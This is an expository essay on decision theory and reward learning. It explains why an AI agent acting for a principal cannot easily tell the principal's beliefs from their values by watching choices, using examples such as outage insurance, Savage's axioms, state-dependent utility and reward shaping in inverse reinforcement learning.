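# Separating what a principal believes from what a principal wants when specifying an agent's goals

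## Two explanations for one choice, and when the difference matters

A choice under uncertainty reflects both how likely a person thinks the various outcomes are and how much they value each one. Someone may insure a house because they think a fire is likely, or they may think a fire is unlikely but buy insurance because one would leave them desperate for cash. The purchase looks the same either way. Ericson, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, give other examples. A student may pick a career for love of the work or for the salary they expect from it, and a worker who saves little for retirement may care little about the future or may expect wages to rise. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, had already noted that the same observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

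This difficulty matters in practice when an AI system acts for someone and knows more than they do. If the system copies the person's choices, it also copies their factual mistakes. To correct those mistakes, it first has to work out how much of each choice came from a mistake and how much from what the person cares about.

Some vocabulary helps here. The *principal* is the person or body whose choices the AI system observes and on whose behalf it acts, and the *agent* is the AI system. The remaining terms come from decision theory, mostly from a book that Leonard Savage published in 1954. A *state* is one of the ways the world might turn out, and the principal does not know which. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, this division keeps belief and desire apart: people have beliefs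 about states and desires about outcomes. *Beliefs* are the probabilities that the principal attaches to the states, and *utility* is a number for how much the principal values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act *f* is the utility of its outcome in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up:

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

The theory's rule is to choose the act with the highest total. People often break this rule, but the problem described below arises even for a principal who follows it perfectly.

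### Cover against a power outage

Suppose a principal can buy insurance against a power outage tomorrow. The insurance pays 100 dollars if the power fails and nothing otherwise. The principal would pay at most 10 dollars for it.

At a price of 10, buying leaves the principal 90 better off in an outage and 10 worse off without one. Let *p* be the probability that the principal gives to an outage, and let *m* be the value of an extra dollar during an outage relative to an extra dollar in normal times. If *m* is 11, a dollar during an outage does as much good as eleven in normal times, perhaps because the principal would have to pay for a hotel room and replace a fridge full of medicine. This is different from how unpleasant the outage is, since a principal may hate outages but have nothing to spend money on during one, in which case *m* is 1.

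Being just willing to buy means that the expected gain equals the expected loss:

*p* · *m* · 90 = (1 − *p*) · 10, and so *p* · *m* / (1 − *p*) = 1/9.

That is one equation with two unknowns. In pair A, *p* = 0.10 and *m* = 1, so the principal expects an outage one time in ten and values money the same in both states. In pair B, *p* = 0.01 and *m* = 11, so the principal thinks an outage very unlikely but would badly need the money in one. Both pairs explain the choice exactly, as do infinitely many others, such as *p* = 0.02 with *m* at about 5.4.

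The arithmetic follows an example in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025), in which a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. An analyst who assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may well value money more if he recovers, and without the analyst's assumption her indifference determines only a ratio of the kind above.

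Now let an agent take over the principal's purchases. It has the grid operator's records and knows that the true probability of an outage is 1%. The insurer offers the same cover at 5, so that buying brings a net 95 in an outage and costs 5 otherwise. In dollars of normal times, the purchase is worth:

- under pair A, 0.01 · 1 · 95 − 0.99 · 5 = −4
- under pair B, 0.01 · 11 · 95 − 0.99 · 5 = +5.5

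The agent should decline if A is right and buy if B is right. Without the agent, the principal would buy in both cases, since 5 is below the 10 they were willing to pay.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's probability of an outage | 10% | 1% |
| Worth of money in an outage (*m*) | 1 | 11 |
| Highest price the principal would pay | 10 | 10 |
| Value of cover at 5, on the principal's probability | +5 | +5.5 |
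| Value of cover at 5, on the true probability | −4 | +5.5 |
| Highest price worth paying, on the true probability | 1 | 10 |

The third and last rows correspond to a distinction in insurance economics. Spinnewijn (2017), in *Heterogeneity, Demand for Insurance, and Adverse Selection*, distinguishes the *revealed value* of insurance, the highest price at which a person buys it, from its *true value*, what the cover is worth to that person. The two values differ by 9 dollars under A and are equal under B. The gap can be large enough to change policy conclusions. Differences in risk explain only part of why some people buy insurance and others do not, and economists had tended to attribute the rest to preferences. Spinnewijn reworked earlier estimates for employer-provided health insurance, assuming that a quarter of that remainder came from frictions such as misperceived risk or inertia, and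 the estimated welfare cost of inefficient pricing doubled.

Home insurance is a close real-life parallel to the outage example. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied how customers chose their deductible, the part of a loss they pay themselves. Most paid well above the expected value for a low deductible. In a standard model, risk aversion alone could explain this only if it were implausibly high. Ericson and colleagues point out that distorted beliefs about the chance of a claim would explain the same purchases. An agent that simply renewed these policies every year would give some customers what they want, but for many others it would quite possibly repeat a mistake.

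### When any explanation will do

For many jobs the agent does not need to decide between A and B. An act that gives the principal *x* dollars in an outage and *y* dollars otherwise has expected utility *p* · *m* · *x* + (1 − *p*) · *y*. Because every fitting pair satisfies the equation above, this equals (1 − *p*) · (*x*/9 + *y*). The factor (1 − *p*) is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of acts depends only on *x*/9 + *y*, whichever pair is right. For example, both pairs imply that the principal will buy cover that pays 200 if the price is 15 and refuse it if the price is 25. An agent whose only task is to predict the principal's purchases of outage cover, or to repeat them while the principal is away, can therefore use either pair without error.

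Tsakas makes the same point about the wife's insurance choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, says more generally that we can predict much of what a person will do from the product of probability and utility for each outcome in each state, without separating the two. He adds that prediction can fail in some strategic settings that unfold over time.

Some work on AI alignment deliberately takes this route. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies the assistance game, a model in which a human and an AI system share one utility function that only the human knows. The system learns a combined value for each act directly from the human's choices and never splits it into belief and taste. This lets it fit people whose choices break the usual assumptions. But Benavoli and colleagues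 accept that a human and a machine with the same tastes may decide differently when their beliefs differ, and that this undermines the guarantees they had proved about the machine remaining under human supervision. They leave the problem to future work. In the outage example, such a system would learn that the principal ranks cover at 5 above no cover, but it would have no separate belief to update when told that the true probability is 1%.

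The two pairs have different implications when the agent has better information than the principal, and also when the facts change and the principal hears about it. Suppose the grid operator announces a 5% chance of an outage and the principal believes it. Under A, the principal will now pay at most 5 for the cover, because their estimate of the chance of an outage has halved. Under B, they will pay up to about 37, because their estimate has risen fivefold. So even an agent that only makes predictions will mispredict what the principal pays if it picked the wrong pair.

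New kinds of choices have the same effect. Suppose the outage has begun, so its probability no longer matters, and a lender offers 100 dollars now in exchange for 300 once the power is back. The loan is a loss of 200 under A and a gain of 800 under B, but the agent could not have learned which is right from any amount of data on the principal's insurance purchases. In Tsakas's example, whether the wife will book a holiday for next summer depends on what she really believes about her husband's recovery.

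Sometimes the goal is to learn what someone believes. Baccelli imagines a person who consults a local expert to forecast an election in a remote country. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but she considers his victory such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her if it happened. She therefore won't bet on him, and anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose.

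Whether the agent should act on the corrected belief is a separate question. The case for doing so is strong with outage cover, because under A the principal wants the cover only for the money, and at a price of 5 it loses money. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a person values smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a weaker demand, that a system should at least not worsen the factual errors behind a person's preferences. A principal may also want to make the final decision even when they are wrong, as a policy for keeping humans in control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises that possibility and observes that rules for when to defer to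 people may themselves depend on people's beliefs. For instance, an agent that defers only when the principal is more likely to be right still has to know what the principal thinks.

### Units and noise

Two other kinds of uncertainty about a principal's utility look similar but do far less harm. One arises because utility has no natural unit or zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet has 0, and being dry and free has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities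 therefore affect the choice. But multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

In the outage example, counting in cents turns −4 and +5.5 into −400 and +550, which doesn't change the agent's decision. But going from A to B multiplies the value of money by 11 in the outage state only. It also lowers the probability of an outage, so an observer can't detect the change from the purchases alone.

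The other kind is random noise. A principal near the margin may buy at 10 one day and refuse the next, or press the wrong button. Benavoli and colleagues model such slips by adding random error to the value of each act, as is common in machine learning. More data reduces the effect of this noise, so a thousand purchases and refusals would show that the principal's limit is close to 10, but they would leave *p* and *m* exactly as uncertain as before. Research on reward learning, in which a system infers a *reward function* (the version of utility for decisions that unfold in steps), makes the same distinction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that several reward functions will often fit a source of data even when the data are infinite, and that this is harmless if they all lead to the same results in use. *Partial Identifiability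 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise judges an ambiguity by how the inferred reward will be used.

Unlike noise, a false belief pushes every choice the same way. *ARCHES* warns that a model that makes no allowance for false beliefs will interpret failure through error as a wish to fail. In the outage example, an agent that assumes the principal knows the true 1% will infer that *m* is 11, and will go on paying high prices for a need that may not exist. The opposite assumption is no safer. If the agent assumes money is worth the same in both states, it will infer a belief of 10%, "correct" it to 1%, and may cancel cover that the principal badly needs.

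People consider both explanations when they interpret someone's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), an early AI study of the problem, showed subjects short episodes of a person choosing where to eat, without telling them what the person liked or assuring them that the person's beliefs were accurate. The subjects favoured explanations based on preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing that a particular donut store was open, over explanations based on inconsistency across time.

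The agent's builder first works out which pairs of belief and value fit the principal's choices, and whether those pairs recommend different acts in the job the agent will do. If they don't, the builder doesn't need to decide between them. If they do, the easiest remedy is to ask the principal how likely they think an outage is, though paying them for accuracy can distort the answer because the payment is itself another bet on the outage. If asking isn't enough, the builder can offer the principal new choices, designed so that A and B imply different answers. It makes sense to write the goal down only after these steps, recording belief and value separately and stating which one the agent may revise. If both pairs are still possible, the agent needs a rule for acting under that doubt, because the insurer's offer at 5 won't stay open indefinitely.

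## Why betting choices do not reveal beliefs when the principal has a stake

In the outage example, a single purchase left two unknowns. More purchases would not resolve them, even if the agent could watch the principal choose between every possible pair of acts, because the principal may have a *stake*, meaning any reason why a gain matters more to them in one state than in another. A fridge full of medicine gives someone a stake in an outage, and an existing investment can also create a stake. The forum post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* points out that a person may take a bet to hedge a risk in their portfolio, which makes the bet a poor guide to what they expect.

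In the general case, which decision theorists call *state-dependent utility*, the same outcome, such as 100 dollars, is worth more in one state than in another. Choices alone cannot rule out this possibility.

### The rescaling argument

Suppose the principal maximises expected utility, with probabilities *p* and a utility function *u* that is the same in every state. Now take any other probabilities *q*, as long as they give every state a positive probability, and define a new utility for each state *s*:

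*u*ₛ(*x*) = (*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)) · *u*(*x*)

If *q* makes a state half as likely as *p* does, outcomes in that state now count double. When we work out the expected utility of an act *f*, the two changes cancel:

Σ *q*(*s*) · *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *q*(*s*) · (*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

Every act keeps the same expected value, so the new belief–utility pair ranks all acts as the old one did. Baccelli (2019) presents the argument in this form in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The same rescaling turns pair A of the outage example into pair B. It lowers the probability of an outage from 10% to 1% and multiplies utility by 10 in an outage and by 0.90/0.99, about 0.91, otherwise. The ratio of the two factors is 11.

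Since *q* could be almost anything, an analyst could explain the same choices by saying that the principal thinks an outage is 50% likely or 99% likely. With a finite number of states, the analyst could even claim that the principal thinks all of them are equally likely. Economists call a quantity *identified* when the data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. In this sense, even a complete record of choices leaves beliefs almost entirely unidentified. The analyst can also add a different constant to utility in each state without changing any choice, so insurance purchases don't show how much the principal dislikes the outage itself.

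A principal's choices can still show that they think a state is possible. If they ever care which outcome they get in that state, they must give it positive probability. But if they don't care, they may think the state is impossible, or they may think it is possible and still not care, like the election expert who would not bet on the candidate she dreaded.

### What Savage's theorem delivers

Savage (1954) proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a set of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event. This seems to contradict the argument above, but the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this condition a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply, and concludes that probabilities obtained this way do not necessarily represent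 anyone's beliefs.

Two of the axioms, P3 and P4, seem to ensure that betting choices reveal beliefs. P3 requires that someone who prefers one outcome to another outright also prefers it when they would get it only if a particular event happens, except for events in which they don't care what they get. P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on.

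To show what the axioms detect, Baccelli uses the case of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to discover it by offering him bets. If she lives, *x* dollars have utility *x* for him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change the utility of money for him. Mr Smith gives the operation an even chance of success in every case except the ascetic one, where he gives it a two-in-three chance.

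| If she dies, Mr Smith becomes | Utility of *x* dollars then | Axiom he violates | Chance of success that Savage's method infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | P4 | none |
| Ascetic | −*x* | P3 | none |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | neither | 2/3 |
| Devastated | constant | neither | 1 |

Changing the prize reveals the cautious husband's stake in the outcome. Suppose he can bet either on the operation failing or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of 100 dollars, he prefers the second bet, which is worth 0.1 · 100 = 10 to him, while the bet on failure is worth 0.5 · √100 = 5. With a prize of 9 dollars, he prefers the bet on failure, which is worth 1.5, while the second is worth 0.9. This reversal violates P4. The ascetic prefers more money to less overall but would want less of it as a widower, which violates P3.

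The downhearted husband passes both tests. He wants more money whether or not his wife lives, and because her death would halve the utility of every prize, the prize never affects which event he would rather bet on. But a dollar won on success is worth twice as much to him as a dollar won on failure, and someone using Savage's method would interpret this as a belief that success is twice as likely.

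P3 and P4 therefore test whether a person has state-independent *preferences*, meaning that they rank outcomes and risks the same way in every state. They do not test for state-independent *utility*, which requires each outcome to be worth the same in every state. Someone can have the first without the second, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by a constant has the same effect on choices as changing that state's probability. The principal of pair B, for whom every dollar is worth eleven times as much in an outage, satisfies both axioms, so an agent could not learn from these tests how much more they need the money in an outage.

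Dropping the two axioms and letting preferences vary from state to state doesn't recover the beliefs either. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) develops a version of Savage's theory in which utility depends on the event, and the probabilities in it are not unique.

### One event, two probabilities

Baccelli's 2019 paper gives a simple case. Suppose that, for any outcomes *x* and *y*, someone is indifferent between getting *x* if an event E happens and *y* if it doesn't, and getting *y* if E happens and *x* if it doesn't. This indifference fits a probability of 1/2 for E, which is the usual conclusion. It fits a probability of 1/3 equally well if every outcome is worth twice as much to them when E happens, because 1/3 · 2 = 2/3 · 1.

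Frank Ramsey, who pioneered measuring belief by bets, built his method on an event of this kind. He called it "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care whether it happens. Some of his followers instead define the term by the pattern of indifference just described. Baccelli objects that the pattern yields a probability of 1/2 only if we already assume that the value of outcomes doesn't depend on the event. Ramsey's method therefore has the same problem as Savage's.

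The problem can arise even for people who have no strong feelings about the event, as an example that Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published in 1990 shows. The example needs only two currencies. In Baccelli's version, with dollars and euros as the currencies, a dollar buys one euro if E happens and half a euro if it doesn't. Suppose that a person is indifferent between receiving 100 dollars if E happens and receiving 100 dollars if it doesn't.

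An analyst who works in dollars, and assumes a dollar is worth the same whether or not E happens, infers that E has a probability of 1/2. A colleague converts the same two bets into euros. The first is worth 100 euros if E happens, and the second is worth 50 euros if it doesn't. If a euro is worth the same either way, indifference between the bets means that P(E) · 100 = (1 − P(E)) · 50, so P(E) = 1/3.

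Both analysts have followed Savage's method correctly. Each has found that the person satisfies the axioms and has a utility function that is the same in every state when measured in that analyst's currency. They can't both be right about the person's belief, and both may be wrong, since the value of both currencies may depend on E. More bets won't help, because anyone can convert a bet in one currency into a bet in the other. The same problem would arise in using bets to infer how likely people think a recession or a burst of inflation is, because such events change what money is worth to almost everyone.

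### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Aumann first raised the case of Mr Smith privately, as an objection to Savage, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). The economist Jacques Drèze published the exchange in 1987.

Savage answered that such examples describe the outcomes wrongly. Mr Smith would receive either "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" or "50 dollars and the operation has failed". These are different outcomes, so they can have different utilities without violating any axiom. The reply is somewhat plausible, since people do consider their circumstances when they think about what they will get, and Baccelli notes that philosophers often sympathise with it.

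Including the state in the outcomes creates a problem, however. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, and some of these assignments are now impossible, such as an act that yields "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Nobody can offer Mr Smith that act or see whether he would choose it. Mononen objects in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that Savage's probabilities then depend crucially on imaginary acts. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways of handling such acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs. In the outage example, the agent would have to find out how much the principal would pay for "100 dollars during an outage" delivered on a day when the power is on.

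Baccelli adds that the reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely use it, for instance when they assume the value of money depends on a person's health.

### Is there a belief behind the bets?

Many economists keep the convention that utility is the same in every state, and there is a good case for it. For plenty of events, such as a coin toss or rain in a city where the principal knows nobody, money is worth the same to the principal either way, so Savage's method gives the right answer. Some of the exceptions can be detected because they violate his axioms P3 or P4. If the aim is only to predict further choices among the same kinds of acts, any pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the principal's choices is good enough.

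*A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency*, a recent paper, offers analysts a way to measure a client's utility independently of the client's beliefs. Its central requirement is that if bets on one event place an outcome midway in utility between two others, bets on a different event should too. This is a useful check on the measurements, but the downhearted husband would pass it, since halving all the utilities in one state doesn't change which outcomes are midway between others. Baccelli also doubts that economists can defend the convention as a harmless simplification, since insurance economists do without it.

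A more radical response denies that there is a real belief to find. On this view, a probability is one parameter in a formula that summarises choices, and asking whether the person's real belief is 1/2 or 1/3 is like asking whether a distance is really in miles or kilometres. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) belongs to a line of work that uses a single value for each outcome in each state and does not divide it into belief and utility. Nau, a decision theorist at Duke University, works with observable betting rates for money, also called risk-neutral probabilities. In the outage example, this rate is 10% under both pairs.

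Nau argues that a person can update betting rates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, without anyone knowing the "true" probabilities behind them. This holds if the person has no intrinsic interest in the evidence, and no influence over it, once the truth of the hypothesis is given. Suppose a storm warning is three times as likely on the eve of an outage as at other times. The warning triples the odds of an outage, from 1/9 to 1/3 under pair A and from 1/99 to 1/33 under pair B. Multiplying these odds by the value of money in an outage (1 under A and 11 under B) gives 1/3 in both cases, so the principal will now pay up to 25 dollars whichever pair is right.

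An agent could therefore apply the warning's effect without separating belief from value, because a warning multiplies whatever odds the principal already had. But if the agent knows that the true probability is 1%, that probability replaces the principal's odds, and the correction depends on which pair of belief and value is right. So anyone building an agent to correct its principal's mistakes has a practical reason to reject the view that belief is only a parameter.

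There is also a more general argument that bets can miss a real belief. Mrs Smith needs her husband's medical opinion, and a betting rate that mixes it with his grief is no use to her. This example may not prove that he has such an opinion, since the story simply stipulates it. Mononen's seat belt example is harder to dismiss. Some people don't wear seat belts because the belts are uncomfortable, and others because they think only reckless drivers have accidents. A government that wants to change their behaviour should redesign the belts for the first group and run an information campaign for the second. Both groups behave alike today, but they would respond differently to the campaign, so the difference between them is real even though their present choices don't show it.

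If bets can't reveal a person's belief, the obvious alternative is to ask. Baccelli quotes Nau as writing in 2001 that true probability makes sense only as a basic notion, "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports". Mr Smith can say how likely his wife is to survive without anyone first having to work out what money would mean to him as a widower. But economists preferred bets because a bet is meant to show a belief the person is ready to act on, which an unsubstantiated report doesn't guarantee.

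Drèze still relied on choices, but argued that they identify beliefs only when people can influence the event. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey of the field, also mentions hypothetical preferences as a way to identify beliefs when people have no such influence.

### Principals who do not maximise expected utility

The rescaling argument depends on the principal having one probability for each state and using it to evaluate every act. Many people who are unsure of the odds don't behave like that. In a common alternative model, *maxmin expected utility*, a person has a set of probability distributions and judges each act by the one least favourable to it.

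Suppose the principal thinks the chance of an outage is between 5% and 20%. They will judge an act that leaves them better off in an outage than without one as if the chance were 5%, and an act that leaves them worse off in an outage as if it were 20%. Their behaviour therefore changes at the point where they are equally well off in both states. An observer who finds that point learns which outcomes with and without an outage the principal values equally, something the choices of an expected-utility maximiser can't reveal.

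Mononen illustrates this with health insurance and a person so averse to uncertainty that they treat every probability of injury as possible. Such a person judges a policy only by the worse of two states, being injured or being healthy, so they buy cover until they would be equally well off in both. The amount they buy shows how much cover makes their utility equal in the two states.

The algebra is just as simple. Let an analyst multiply the probability of an outage by *a* and the probability of no outage by *b*, adjusting utility to compensate. The new numbers must still add up to one. For an expected-utility maximiser with a 10% belief, this gives one equation:

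0.10*a* + 0.90*b* = 1

It has infinitely many solutions, including *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.1, which is pair B. For the principal with a range of 5% to 20%, the same *a* and *b* have to work at both ends:

0.05*a* + 0.95*b* = 1

0.20*a* + 0.80*b* = 1

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, which leaves everything as it was. The set of probabilities is identified.

Baccelli (2019) generalises this reasoning by treating maxmin and many similar models as cases in which the probabilities vary with the act. Baccelli argues that choices identify beliefs if at least as many of these probabilities are linearly independent as there are states. (Probabilities are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others.) The argument assumes that utility doesn't also vary with the act. If it could, the analyst could rescale for each act separately and the original problem would return. Baccelli admits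 that this assumption is weaker than Savage's but similar in kind. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) adds that even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser's choices can be represented in ways that vary with the act.

Mononen found a mistake in the 2019 result. Suppose there are two states, and a person values every act at the average of its two payoffs, except that for the act paying nothing in either state, the formula puts all the probability on the first state. The list now contains two linearly independent probabilities, as the result requires. But an act that pays nothing is worth zero under any probability, so the second probability never changes the value of an act. The person behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser, and their choices reveal no more about their beliefs than before. Mononen shows that an earlier theorem of Drèze's fails for a similar reason.

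Mononen's own version counts only the probabilities needed to explain the choices, and it requires the person to be unsure about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter to them. Under this condition, which Mononen calls full-dimensional uncertainty, choices identify the range of beliefs and the differences in utility across states for a wide family of models that includes maxmin. Mononen therefore calls the failure of choices to reveal beliefs under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

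The description is mathematically fair, but expected utility is also the standard account of how a rational person should choose, so the exception includes the principals who are rational by that standard. In these models, choices also reveal beliefs only where the beliefs are unsettled. If the principal has read the outage statistics and settled on a single figure, their choices no longer identify that figure, even if they remain unsure about many other things.

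Baccelli warns that a set of probabilities inferred from choices also seems to mix what a person believes with how much they dislike uncertainty. A principal who acts as if the chance of an outage lay between 5% and 20% may believe that, or may have a narrower range in mind and be cautious. Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, proposes a model that separates imprecise beliefs from tastes that vary with the state. According to Mononen, however, the model assumes that the best and worst acts have the same utility in every state, which restores part of Savage's convention.

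The problem persists in some models outside expected utility. Under *rank-dependent* utility, a state's weight depends on how its outcome ranks among the act's outcomes, so a person may, for example, give extra weight to the worst case. Mononen reports that *On the robustness of indeterminacy in subjective probability* (2020) contains a two-state example in which choices identify beliefs. But Karni (2020), in *On the indeterminacy of the representation of beliefs by probabilities*, shows that when the probabilities depend on rank, choices identify neither probabilities nor utilities.

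An agent using these results must therefore know a good deal about how its principal deals with uncertainty before it can infer anything from the principal's bets. Baccelli, who did much to show that identification is possible, regards the lack of a straightforward answer as "an admission of failure" for the project of inferring beliefs from choices.

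## What stays undetermined when goals are inferred from behaviour over time

Most of what an AI agent might do for a principal involves a series of decisions, each affecting the situation in which the next is made. Watching someone's behaviour for months generally doesn't separate their beliefs from their values, even though it yields far more data than a few insurance purchases. It also adds an ambiguity between what the principal enjoys now and what they expect to gain later.

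Economists study this problem as *dynamic discrete choice*, and machine-learning researchers study it as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they have converged on much the same mathematics.

In the shared model, a *state* is the situation at a given step, and the principal chooses an action *a* in each state *s*. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is what the action is worth to them immediately. The transition probability *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is how likely they think it is that the action will lead to state *s*′. The discount factor *β*, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The long-run value of an action combines all of these:

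*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* · Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

Here *V*(*s*′) is the value of being in state *s*′ and choosing from there on. An observer who watches for long enough can learn the principal's *policy*, the probability *π*(*a*|*s*) of each action in each state. Inferring *r*, *p* and *β* from the policy is harder.

### Nine unknowns and two observations

Suppose the principal in the outage example owns an old generator. There are two states, power on and power off, and each hour the principal either tries to start the generator or leaves it alone. A full description of what the principal wants and believes needs nine numbers. Four are rewards, one for each combination of state and action. Another four are the probabilities that the power will be on in the next hour, again one for each combination. The last is a discount factor. The policy consists of only two numbers,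 the probability of trying to start the generator when the power is on and the probability of trying when it is off.

Both fields usually assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In suitable units, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their long-run values:

log(*π*(*a*|*s*) / *π*(*a*′|*s*)) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)

Choice frequencies therefore reveal only differences in long-run value. If the principal tries the generator in 73% of the hours without power, trying it has a long-run value 1 higher for them than leaving it alone.

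Many combinations of belief and reward could produce that value of 1. Suppose an attempt costs 1 in fuel and effort, and ignore discounting and repeated attempts. An optimistic principal thinks the generator will start half the time and values success at 4, so an attempt is worth 0.5 · 4 − 1 = 1. A needy principal thinks it will start a quarter of the time and values success at 8, so an attempt is worth 0.25 · 8 − 1 = 1. As with the insurance purchases, only the product of belief and value shows in the behaviour. The agent, which has the service records, then tells both principals that the true chance is 0.25. An attempt is still worth 1 to the needy principal, but it is now worth 0.25 · 4 − 1 = 0 to the optimistic one, who becomes indifferent.

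Knowing the principal's beliefs would not be enough to determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It proves that the observer can still assign any long-run value to each state, and that for each such assignment exactly one reward function makes the observed policy optimal, so one number per state remains undetermined. In the generator example, the observer has four unknown rewards and two observations, so two numbers remain undetermined even when the principal's beliefs are known.

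### Rewards that fit the data and fail elsewhere

The remaining freedom has a simple form, which machine-learning researchers call *reward shaping*. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each state and replace the reward with

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* · Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) · *h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

The added terms increase the principal's reward for an action by the expected *h* of the state it leads to, then subtract that state's *h* from the reward at the next step. On average the two cancel, so the policy stays the same.

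For the optimistic principal, the observer could add the expected benefit of success, 0.5 · 4 = 2, to the reward for an attempt and subtract 4 from the reward for a running generator. An attempt then has an immediate reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and a running generator adds nothing. This reward function describes someone who likes pulling the starter cord and doesn't care about electricity, yet it fits the observed behaviour perfectly. An observer can always construct such a reward by taking the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, as Rawat and Rust point out. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the principal considers only the immediate reward.

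The problem arises when the generator changes. The table shows the net value of an attempt and how often the principal would try, assuming everyone knows the new chance of success.

| New chance of starting | Optimistic principal (success worth 4) | Needy principal (success worth 8) | Shaped reward (1 per attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, from the service records | 0 (50%) | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |
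| 0.75, after a repair | 2 (88%) | 5 (99%) | 1 (73%) |
| 0, broken | −1 (27%) | −1 (27%) | 1 (73%) |

An agent using the shaped reward would predict that the principal will keep pulling the cord of a broken generator as often as before, and if it acted on that reward, it would pull the cord for them.

Shaping is harmless if the advance depends on the state that the action actually leads to, because a broken generator would then never trigger it. Cao and colleagues note an earlier result that such shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. The failure comes from storing an average. The 2 in the example is 0.5 · 4, so what looks like a taste partly reflects the principal's belief.

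Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues that shows the effect in a simulated four-legged "ant". The researchers disabled two of its legs after training. A method whose learned reward depended on how the body had moved in training failed completely, while one that separated out the shaping term allowed the ant to learn to crawl. The second method's guarantee holds only when actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward depends only on the state, but the generator example meets neither condition.

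### What the usual fixes assume

The most common fix is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the principal's beliefs equal the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate *p* by counting what happens after each action. But if the principal's beliefs are false, the observer will mistake them for needs, like the agent that assumed the principal knew the true chance of an outage. If the generator's true chance is 0.25, the observer will conclude that success is worth 8, even when the principal is the optimistic one.

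Some newer methods are *model-free*, meaning they learn from recorded transitions without estimating any probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. The records show what happened after each action, which may differ from what the principal expected.

The assumption can work well in familiar settings. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers often know the roads they use, so their beliefs may be close to the truth. Some of the economic models surveyed were fitted only to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

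But assuming that beliefs are unbiased can distort the results. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a study that found significantly biased beliefs at Burger King. When the researchers imposed unbiased beliefs on the same data, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition.

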